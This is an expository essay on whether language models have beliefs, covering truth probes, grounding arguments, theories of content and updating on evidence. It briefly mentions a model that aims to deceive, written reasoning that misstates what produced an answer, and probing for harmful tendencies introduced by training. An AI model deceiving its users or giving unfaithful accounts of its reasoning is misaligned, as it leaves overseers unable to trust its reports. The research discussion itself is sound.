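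A tangled map reconstructed from a network's outputs could result from a bad internal map or from errors in tracking position on a good one. A driver with a perfect map still gets lost if she is wrong about which corner she is at. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines the network trained on random routes and reports a highly faithful internal map, with interventions indicating that the network uses it to navigate. On this evidence, a representationalist could attribute mostly true beliefs about the streets to that network and explain its mistakes by how it tracks its position. The new analysis doesn't settle whether the networks trained on other kinds of route have equally good maps.

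### Four requirements for a belief-like state

A representation of a board is easier to test than a belief, because we know what the network needs it for. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for judging whether researchers have found an internal state that marks claims in general as true or false. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the probe's answers are mostly correct on claims the model should have true beliefs about. If a probe got half of a hundred easy claims like "Paris is in France" wrong, the state it had found couldn't help to explain the model's success. But we can check accuracy only on questions with settled answers, which excludes questions about free will. On settled questions, other properties tend to coincide with truth, so a state that tracked whether most Westerners accept a claim would do almost as well.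 Popular misconceptions, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, would help to distinguish that state from one that tracks truth.

*Coherence* means that the answers fit together. If a probe gives "seven is larger than two" a probability of 0.9, it should give "two is smaller than seven" about 0.9 as well, and "seven is not larger than two" about 0.1. Its probabilities should also be coherent for combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1.

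In 2022, Burns and colleagues used this idea to train probes without any labels. If p is the probability for a claim and q the probability for its negation, their loss was

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The loss is low whenever the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0. The formula doesn't include truth, so a state that tracked Western opinion, or what is true in a particular novel, could also produce a low loss.

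*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works for every subject. A probe that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail this requirement. Uniformity would let researchers trust a probe on questions whose answers they can't check. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the requirement is partly for the researchers' benefit, since a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity isn't enough either, because a state that tracked whether a sentence sounded like an encyclopedia might work the same way for numbers, cities and plants. That state would fail on coherence, since "Paris is not in France" sounds just as much like an encyclopedia as "Paris is in France".

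*Use* means that the network relies on the state, as a believer would, to produce its output. Suppose a prompt says that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers edit the state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the state. If it recommends the umbrella however they edit the state, the state fails the test.

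Networks use many states that aren't beliefs, such as the one that distinguishes singular from plural, so a network's use of a state isn't enough to make it a belief. Use is also hard to test, because a model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest model does but produces different outputs from them. A large edit may make answers worse just by damaging the model, so researchers should compare its effect with that of a random edit of the same size.

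### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported probes that classified sentences as true or false with impressive accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the test sentences included statements like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Guessing would score about 50%. The probes of Burns and colleagues were similarly fragile.

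Friedman and Duede review later findings in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026). Marks and Tegmark argued that large enough models represent truth along a clear direction in their activations, and they changed how models treated statements by editing activations along that direction. They had also found that the direction could differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which counts against uniformity. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler then proposed that models have two directions, a general one that separates true from false in every sentence and a *polarity-sensitive* one that reverses when the sentence contains a negation.

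Two directions could explain why the older probes failed. The table gives invented positions along each direction for four kinds of sentence.

| Sentence | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Training a probe only on sentences without "not" doesn't favor either direction, so the probe might add the two and classify any positive total as true. It would then be right about every sentence without "not" and wrong about every sentence with "not". In a real network, the activations vary around these positions, so totals this close to zero would give accuracy closer to chance. This explanation may be incomplete, because training on some negated sentences should have led the probes towards the general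 direction, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it didn't help enough.

Friedman and Duede also cite a 2025 study by Bao and colleagues, who tested truth directions on logical transformations of sentences and on question answering. They think this study and Marks and Tegmark's work suggest that researchers can overcome many of the problems with negation. The later work provides good evidence for accuracy and fair evidence for uniformity. The evidence for use is less clear, since a model may use an internal state to answer "true" or "false" but not to do other tasks, such as planning meals. As of May 2026, Friedman and Duede saw no consensus on whether such systems have beliefs.

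### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to go beyond testing one claim at a time. He proposes *propositional interpretability*, which would explain an AI system in terms of its attitudes towards claims, including its beliefs, goals and suppositions. He argues that researchers need to identify whole claims and not just concepts, because a model with active representations of "kill" and "humans" might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. They also need to identify the system's attitude towards the claim, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

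His long-term goal is *thought logging*, a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 would win, then the goal of making that move. Chalmers expects this to take decades, and finds gaps in each of the existing methods:

- **Probes** need training examples whose truth researchers already know, and usually cover one claim each. They also apply most naturally to belief, with no obvious extension to goals. Feng and colleagues made some progress in 2024 by combining a probe for names with a probe for countries, and a third that works out which name goes with which country, to read off claims like "Greg lives in Italy".
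- **Editing facts** can have patchy effects. Researchers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it even advised people to fly there to see it. But given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower".
- **Sparse autoencoders**, which break activations down into many simpler features, don't need labels. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, but a feature for a bridge isn't a belief about it.
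- **Written reasoning** comes in sentences, so it already looks like a log. However, it can leave out or misstate what actually led to the answer.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a newer method that comes closer to what Chalmers wants. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models, which they call *activation oracles*, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Researchers can ask an oracle about things they didn't train it on, such as a harmful tendency introduced by further training. But an oracle is itself a language model and can produce made-up answers, so researchers still need interventions to check them.

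### Whether inner tests need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that methods like these are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers first study how the system behaves in varied circumstances. Their main example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, if a patient's record says he may be allergic to penicillin, a nurse who believes he probably isn't can still accept that he is and treat him as allergic until a test comes back.

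An acceptance can guide action, fit with a person's other acceptances and concern any subject, so it could meet many of the requirements for belief on Herrmann and Levinstein's list. Friedman and Duede distinguish beliefs from acceptances by how they vary. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with the practical stakes. When a probe is trained on a list of true and false sentences, its training data doesn't include that variation. Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about people whose beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones.

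Friedman and Duede borrow a lesson from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with an electric field, and biologists at first studied them by applying signals across the whole fish. The biologists later watched the fish hunt and realised that prey produces narrow, local signals. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same way, by varying their prompts, tools and earlier conversation. They praise a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. Without using a probe, Geng and colleagues found that both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated the question or read about it.

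The best reply is that researchers can use probes in varied circumstances too. Suppose they give the hospital's assistant the record of the patient who may be allergic and set it two tasks: choosing an antibiotic, and estimating for a survey how many such patients are really allergic. The assistant always avoids penicillin when it chooses. If a probe gives "this patient is allergic" a probability of about 0.1 in both tasks, it isn't just picking up what the assistant accepts for the sake of safety. If the probability rises to 0.9 when the assistant chooses the drug, the probe may well be picking up only that acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing data to make this distinction is a research task in itself. That is true, but the difficulty doesn't show that inner methods can't make the distinction.

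Studying behaviour alone can also mislead researchers. The taxi network's outputs suggested that it had no proper map, and researchers discovered that this was wrong only when they looked inside the network. The grapefruit test did not show whether the hospital's assistant had failed to retrieve the fact about the juice when it planned breakfasts, or had retrieved it but not used it. A reliable probe could tell these apart, because it would give the claim a high probability only if the assistant had retrieved it.

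Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's score on a list of sentences can't establish a belief. They claim that behaviour should come first and provide most of the evidence, not that inner methods are useless. Requiring that the system use an inner state already ties that state to what the system does. The strongest evidence of belief would be a state that stays steady when only the stakes change, changes when the evidence does, and alters the system's plans when researchers edit it. Even then, we would need to know what the state is about, since Othello-GPT's state for E5 could represent a square on a board or only a pattern in lists of moves.

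## Deciding whether its states are about the world

The question of what Othello-GPT's state for E5 is about also arises for language models. A text-only model processes the word "cat" millions of times during training but has no contact with actual cats. If it has an internal state that responds to "cat", "kitten" and "the animal that purrs", is that state about cats or only about words?

The *content* of a state is what it represents as being so, and therefore what would make it true. A state with the content that cats purr is true only if cats purr, but a state with the content that "purr" often follows "cats" could be true even if every cat had always been silent. Only the first could be a belief about cats. Philosophers and AI researchers use *grounding* for whatever connects a state or word to the thing it is about.

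### Three arguments that text is not enough

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happened to look like a drawing of Winston Churchill. The ant had never seen Churchill and wasn't trying to draw anyone, so Putnam thought the trail didn't depict him. He then imagined a machine that could pass for a person in conversation but had no sense organs and could do nothing except produce text. It could talk about apples but couldn't recognise one. Putnam saw no more reason to think that its word "apple" referred to apples than that the ant's trail depicted Churchill.

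The machine's programmers had seen apples, but Putnam thought this connection was too weak because the machine was insensitive to whether apples still existed. If all apples vanished overnight, it would go on discussing them as before. A chatbot that can't search the web would do the same, unless a user told it that apples had vanished.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own instead of one that people read into them. Suppose someone who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each symbol she looks up is defined by more symbols, and nothing in the dictionary connects any of them to a horse or a river.

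Harnad aimed the symbol grounding problem at programs that follow explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He hoped that neural networks would help by connecting the symbols to sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models face a version of the same problem. These models turn tokens into lists of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers to fit the way tokens occur together in text. The numbers therefore seem to be connected only to one another, as the symbols were in the programs Harnad discussed.

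The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the signals without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when the other islander asked about something new, such as how to build a catapult for coconuts.

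Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that, so in their version of the story, the islanders may never notice the switch. The octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, because the octopus has no connection to coconuts. This version of the argument is stronger because it doesn't predict any failure, so better performance can't refute it.

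However, the octopus thought experiment relies on an intuition that not everyone shares. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, and suggest working through the main theories of content to find out.

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against confusing different kinds of grounding. Linking the word "football" to pictures of a pitch, or to words like "goal" and "referee", connects it to other representations. Neither link connects it to actual footballs, which would take what they call *referential grounding*. Giving a model a camera therefore doesn't automatically solve the problem, because its states for images need content too.

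### Carrying information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed that a state can represent the world only if it carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire. On his strict definition, a state carries the information that p if the probability of p is 1 given the state and normal background conditions. Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable.

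The difference matters for a system that learns from reports. Suppose it rains in Bujumbura on 30% of days, and a newspaper reports rain on 90% of the rainy days and, by mistake, on 5% of the dry ones. A model reads a report of rain. The probability that it really rained is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.885.

If an internal state responds reliably to such reports, it carries information about the rain on the looser definition, because it raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.885. On Dretske's definition, it carries information about the report but not about the rain.

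Language models clearly meet the looser condition. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2 models. The results were similar for cities and landmarks, and across different prompts.

The looser condition is too easy to meet, though, since the newspaper also carries information about the rain and believes nothing. It also doesn't explain how a state could be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause and bees sometimes do. If the state represents whatever causes it, its content is "fly or bee", and it is never mistaken. Similarly, a state that responds to true and false reports of rain would mean "it rained, or the newspaper made a mistake". Beliefs can be false, so a theory of belief needs a standard of error.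 (Dretske later looked for one in what a system has learned.)

### Chains of causes

On a simple causal theory of content, a state is about cats if cats cause it in the right way. Similarly, a photograph that looks just like both identical twins is a photograph of the one who stood in front of the camera.

Cats help cause a model's states. They cause people to write about cats, and the text then affects the model's weights and activations. Goldstein and Levinstein say that long causal chains like this might be enough for reference. But the chain also includes the writer's experiences and the text itself, so we need a reason to say that the state is about the cat rather than about either of these.

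Fodor proposed a test for deciding which of a thought's causes the thought is about. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras cause that thought too. Zebras would still cause the thought if painted mules didn't. The thought is therefore about zebras, and someone who has it while looking at a painted mule is wrong.

By this test, a language model's cat state seems to be about text rather than cats. Cats could no longer affect the state if text stopped activating it, whereas existing text would still activate it even if cats stopped causing people to write. But the same reasoning would imply that a person's beliefs about cats are about patterns of light in her eyes. A common reply is that she doesn't depend on any particular pattern of light, since she can see a cat from many angles, and hear or touch it.

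Part of this reply applies to a model. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the study tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin (Lindsey et al.) also found that the same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. So the state needn't be about any particular word. However, the model still reaches that state only through text, while a person who has only read about cats can go and touch one.

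Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) take a different approach, starting with names. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) adapts one of their examples. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. She knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, the Italian mathematician. She refers to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him, and she doesn't need any true beliefs about him to do so.

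Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer in the same way. The words in its training data already have a history of use, so the model is not learning from bare shapes. On this view, Harnad's dictionary example is misleading, because its symbols are connected to the world even if the person looking them up doesn't know how.

This also weakens Putnam's point about the missing apples. A historian can refer to Aristotle's cat because of how the name reached her, even though she would go on talking about the cat whether or not it still existed.

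Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, thought the speaker also had to intend to use the name as others did. A speaker who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Millière and Buckner describe two ways to extend the account to systems that may have no intentions. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference without any intention.

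Even if this account is right, it explains how words keep their reference, and belief requires more. Lucy could believe things before she learned Peano's name. A system that merely repeated "Peano" might use a word that referred to him without having any inner state about him.

### Matching structure

A map represents Burundi as south of Rwanda because the arrangement of its marks matches the arrangement of the countries. According to structural theories, mental states represent the world only if the relations among them match the relations among the things they represent.

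Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2022 test by Patel and Pavlick of whether a language model's states are about the world. They gave GPT-3 grids of 0s containing a single 1, with examples that labelled the 1's position as a direction. After seeing examples from only the north or east of the grid, GPT-3 could correctly label a 1 in the south or west. It also learned the labels when the researchers rotated the grids so that the directions no longer matched ordinary usage. It seemed to have learned from text how the directions relate to each other, and to need only a few examples to apply them to a grid.

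The mathematician Max Newman had explained in 1928 why structure can't be enough, when he criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If all we know about some objects is that they stand in relations with a certain structure, he argued, we know little more than how many objects there are. Any collection of the right size has relations with that structure, because we can define a relation by listing pairs of objects.

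Suppose a network has three states ordered like Uganda, Rwanda and Burundi from north to south. Three cups on a shelf have the same order from left to right, as do any three things we list in sequence, so the order alone doesn't show that the states are about those countries. Similarly, GPT-3's structure of directions fitted both the ordinary grids and the rotated ones, so only the examples it was given could determine which way "north" pointed.

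Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar objection to Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that models can learn meanings from the roles words play in reasoning. The word "and" seems to be a good case for this, since someone who accepts "A and B" should accept A, and should also accept B. But an electrical component called an AND gate has the same structure:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
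| Low voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| Low voltage | High voltage | Low voltage |
| High voltage | Low voltage | Low voltage |
| High voltage | High voltage | High voltage |

The voltages needn't stand for claims. Even if they do, we can't tell from the structure what the gate computes. If high voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". If low voltage means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or".

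Millière and Buckner say that structural matches are easy to find, so a match can give a state content only if the system's success depends on it. A driver's map of Manhattan may also match some arrangement of cups, but it is about Manhattan because she gets to her destination when it matches the streets. A text predictor succeeds when it predicts the next token, so we have to ask whether that success depends on a match with the world or only with what people write.

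### Inferring what produced the text

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment on artificial sequences as evidence that networks do something similar.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network used for most language models, on data from *hidden Markov models*. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. The network receives only the tokens, not the states.

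Suppose such a process emits 0 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. If an observer thinks both states are equally likely and then sees a 0, she should update the probability of A to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.818.

She should then allow for the chance that the process has moved. If it switches state one time in ten, the probability that it is now in A is 0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 ≈ 0.755. In general, the update is

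η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η lists the current probabilities of the hidden states, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving, for each state, the probability that the process emits token x and moves to each of the states. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so that dividing makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

Probability theorists call a list like η a *belief state*, meaning a distribution over hidden states given the observations so far. A network that encodes one does not necessarily have a belief in the philosophical sense.

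One process that Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle. The belief states that a perfect observer would reach formed a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to look for this pattern in the network's final layer, which had 64 activations at each position, and found a close copy. The copy emerged gradually during training. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, the pattern still appeared in the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each input had the wrong one, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle, so the regression is unlikely to have created the pattern itself.

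An experiment with another process showed that a network can encode more than it needs to predict the next token. This process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the first bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the third will match the second if the first was 0, and differ from it if the first was 1. An observer's belief state should therefore depend on the first bit, even though her prediction for the second is the same either way.

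Shai and colleagues found that the network's activations reflected such differences once they combined all its layers. The distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances between activations, compared with 31% for the distances between next-token predictions. Someone else had built a network by hand that solved the task perfectly without arranging its activations this way, so the result wasn't inevitable.

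The experiment is good evidence that training on prediction can lead a network to encode what its input suggests about a hidden cause. The octopus would need to do the same to learn about the islands from the signals. But the experiment doesn't establish what the network's states refer to. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences, and they expect networks to learn the simplest description that captures what the sequences reveal about the future. This is a case of Newman's objection, since a program, a set of loaded coins or the weather could have produced the tokens, and nothing in the sequences would show which.

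The hidden causes of ordinary text also include its writers. Shai and colleagues say that a model trained on text from many users would need to infer which user it was dealing with. To predict what follows "The shape of the Earth is", it helps to know whether the writer believes in a flat Earth. A network could therefore be very good at inferring hidden causes and still encode mainly what writers think.

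Belief requires still more. Shai and colleagues showed that the activations encode belief states, but they didn't test whether the network uses them to make its updates. They also studied only processes with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. A process that generated natural language would have far more states than a network has activations, so any belief states in a language model would have to be heavily compressed.

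### What training selects for

Function-based theories, or *teleosemantics*, such as the one Ruth Millikan developed in 1984, explain a state's content by what the state is supposed to do. On these theories, evolution can give a state a function, just as it gave hearts the function of pumping blood. A state can then be wrong by failing to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump blood.

A favourite example is the toad, which has a visual state that makes it snap at small, dark, moving things. Karen Neander held that this state represents small, dark, moving things, because responding to them helped toads catch flies. Millikan paid more attention to how an animal uses a state. On her approach, the toad's state means something closer to "food", since snapping helped the toad's ancestors only when it got them food. If a toad snaps at a moving black bead, it has made a mistake on Millikan's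 account but not on Neander's.

Training a network is also a kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights in a useful direction, but they don't think this difference matters for content. It is harder to say what training selects a network's states to do.

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" because they combine pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest reading this as a claim about function. On this reading, training rewards a model only for predicting text, so its states have the function of tracking text and can't represent anything else. Millière and Buckner cite Butlin's 2021 work in support of doubts that next-token prediction can give a network's states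 functions involving the world.

The simple form of this argument would also apply to toads. Evolution favoured toads that left more descendants, but a toad's visual state is about the thing in front of it. Tracking flies helped toads eat and so leave descendants. Similarly, tracking the world could help a model predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook.

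Whether matching the world helps a network predict text depends on the internal state. Suppose the training documents give many distances between pairs of towns, but never the distance from Arden to Brill. A network whose internal map places all the towns correctly can predict the distance a new document will give for that pair. The map reduces the loss because the towns are in those places and the writers measured the distances. There is a good case that the map has the function of tracking where the towns are.

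Suppose that nearly every writer has copied the same wrong height for a mountain. Training favours a state that produces the wrong height, so that state seems to have the function of tracking what people write. A single base model could therefore have some states about the world and others about text, and we can't settle which kind they all are just by pointing out that training rewarded prediction.

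Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best case for grounding comes from further training in which people rate a model's answers. The raters prefer accurate answers, so the training favours internal states that help the model be accurate about the world. If that's right, a model can have states about cats without ever seeing one. A model trained on images could also lack states about the world, if nothing in its training selected for them. They therefore conclude that neither a body nor training on images is necessary or sufficient for grounding.

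They don't claim that such models understand language or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that they also allow that grounding is possible in limited domains without human ratings, and asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would meet one requirement for belief, since a state can't be a belief about cats unless it is about cats, but it wouldn't show that the model takes anything to be true.

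The argument from ratings also has a gap. Raters reward answers they think are accurate, so if they all accept the wrong height for the mountain, they will reward that too. A state that tracks what the raters believe would lead to ratings at least as high as one that tracks the facts. The gap is smaller where raters check answers before scoring them.

### A believer without a history

In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree in a swamp into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks to Davidson's house, seems to recognise his friends and continues writing his philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and could not mean what Davidson meant by "house".

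On a theory that bases function on past selection, Swampman at first has no beliefs, because neither evolution nor learning selected any of his states. (His heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood, either.) Many people find this hard to accept. Swampman would jump out of the way of an oncoming car and warn anyone beside him. A dispositionalist who counts these reactions as enough for belief would say that he believed a car was coming.

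Suppose, similarly, that a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained assistant. The accidental assistant would give the same answers as the trained one, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. On the selection theory, the trained assistant could have states about cats, but the accidental one couldn't. When a company copies the trained assistant to another server, it does so because the assistant works, so the copy shares the original's history and could also have states about cats.

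Whether a state is a belief might depend on its history, just as whether a banknote is counterfeit depends on where it came from. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink and paper as a real note and buys just as much until someone discovers its origin. However, we mostly attribute beliefs to explain what someone does, and Swampman's missing history makes no difference to how he reacts to the car. Someone who thinks he has beliefs could base the functions of his states on what they do for him now, but would then need to explain which of their effects count as successes, because otherwise the states couldn't be wrong.

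Every assistant has a training history, so in practice nobody needs to decide about one that arose by accident. But if selection determines what a network's states are about, tests on the finished network can't settle the question alone. Researchers would also need to know which texts developers trained it on and which answers they rewarded.

### What the outputs mean

An English speaker who knows no French can read a French sentence aloud from a phonetic script. She has beliefs, but the sentence doesn't express any of them. Goldstein and Levinstein use a case like this to separate whether a model's outputs mean anything from whether it has a mind.

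Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs are meaningless, because words on a particular occasion have a meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and language models have none. For example, "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says it because she thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it's a cricket bat. They would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would nevertheless say that she said something false, because she meant the animal.

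They argue that intentions are needed more generally, because any string of sounds or marks could mean many different things in different languages. In Canada, "There is something in the boot" would be about footwear, but in Britain it could be about a car. A speaker needn't think about these conventions explicitly, as long as the right concept in her mind leads her to use the word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that models lack even these undemanding intentions. The tokens a model processes are common strings of characters, which may not be units of meaning. The model gets the same numbers for "bat" whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. When it answers a question about how to get across New York, they say, it calculates which tokens are likely and has no memories of the city to consult.

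Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a model's outputs. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model mentions bats, she will sensibly take "bats" to mean the animals. They call this *ersatz meaning*, because the reader supplies it by pretending that a competent speaker produced the words. She could do the same if an ant happened to trace out a sentence.

A language model starts with the same numbers for every occurrence of the token "bat", but Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then adjusts them to fit the context. The model's activations for "bat" after "The vet examined the" can therefore differ from those after "The cricketer dropped the". The model isn't limited to a single state for both meanings of the word, though whether this difference amounts to an intention is a further question.

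We could test how much such a state affects the model's use of a word. Suppose a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, in a story where earlier sentences make clear that the bat is an animal. Researchers then edit the activations for "bat" to resemble those the word has in stories about cricket. If the next sentence changes from someone calling a wildlife rescuer to someone looking for a ball, the state was helping to determine how the model used the word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a speaker's concept a similar role.

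If nothing earlier in the text settles which kind of bat it is, there may be no answer until the model writes more. Regenerating the next sentence could bring in a vet one time and a cricketer the next, as in the game of twenty questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have a good case that "bat" has no definite meaning there, but this doesn't show that all the model's outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the training text were otherwise the same, including its statistics, a model would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs respond to statistics instead of meaning.

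Something similar is true of people, though. In 1975, Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. Someone who grew up there could have learned to use the word "water" just as we do, with nothing inside her to show the difference, but her word would refer to the other liquid. Most philosophers who accept this example conclude that what we mean depends partly on our surroundings, not that our word "water" is meaningless. If so, a model's words may still mean something in our world even though it would have the same weights in a world where people spoke English*.

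Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, the hospital's assistant could still have an inner state that represents grapefruit juice as dangerous with simvastatin. Its sentences would then be evidence about that state, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are wrong, the sentence "Grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin" could be meaningful and true even if the assistant that produced it had no belief about juice.

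## Checking for correction by the world

Suppose the makers of simvastatin changed the drug so that grapefruit juice no longer affected it. A pharmacist would soon read about the change and stop warning her patients. The hospital's language model might keep warning them for years unless someone retrained it or told it about the change. It might have an inner state that is really about the juice and represents it as dangerous, but some philosophers would still deny that it has beliefs about drugs if it can't respond when the facts turn out to be different.

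Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the world we share only if it has "the ability to update beliefs appropriately in the light of evidence from that world". He considers this ability essential for distinguishing truth from falsehood.

### From a bare model to a robot

Shanahan applies his condition to a series of systems, each with more parts than the last. In his view the bare model fails, whatever mechanisms training has produced inside it, because it can't check its words against anything outside itself. He adds that these mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That seems too strong as a claim about training, since an internal map of some towns can lower a network's loss because the towns are where the map puts them. But he is right about the finished model, because its weights would stay the same if engineers moved a road.

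Builders could let the system consult Wikipedia and edit its weights to keep its predictions accurate. Shanahan accepts that this would make it more tempting to attribute beliefs to the system as a whole. He still hesitates, because a person who looks up Burundi changes more than her model of which words follow which. She is an animal who uses language, and she shares a world and an evolutionary history with the people she talks to. These differences don't show that the system fails to update on evidence. Someone who requires only that a believer update on evidence could say that the system does so, at least for facts that Wikipedia's editors keep current.

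Shanahan worries that even a model that takes images as input may lack direct access to the world, because its words may only correlate with what an image shows. Given a photograph of a dog beside a kennel, the model may output "dog" because most of the kennels in its training images had dogs next to them. A tester can check this with photographs that show only a dog or only a kennel. Suppose the model reports a dog in 95 of 100 photographs that show both, 90 of 100 that show only a kennel, and 20 of 100 that show only a dog. These invented results would mean that its reports depend mainly on kennels. Shanahan would be more willing to talk of belief if a system made guesses about an image, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and adjusted its weights when it was wrong. Most of the image models he knew of in 2022 had fixed weights.

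He also considers SayCan, a robot system from 2022 that carries out household tasks. When a user asks it to clean up a spill, a language model scores each possible action for usefulness, and a separate program uses the robot's sensors to score each one for feasibility. Suppose picking up a sponge gets 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in reach, while picking up a towel gets 0.3 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 for the sponge and 0.27 for the towel, so the robot picks up the towel. If someone then puts a sponge on the counter, the robot's choice can change.

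The robot as a whole therefore responds to where the sponge is, but its language model doesn't, since it would give the same scores in an empty room. Shanahan remains cautious even about the whole robot, because it uses language for little except taking instructions and describing simple actions, and because its language model learned from text instead of from talking to people while working alongside them.

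Shanahan follows Wittgenstein's later work in asking how people should use words. When he writes that language models don't literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate for what a model outputs, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. In his 2024 clarification, he says he never meant to make any claim about the metaphysics of belief, including the claim some readers attributed to him, that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs.

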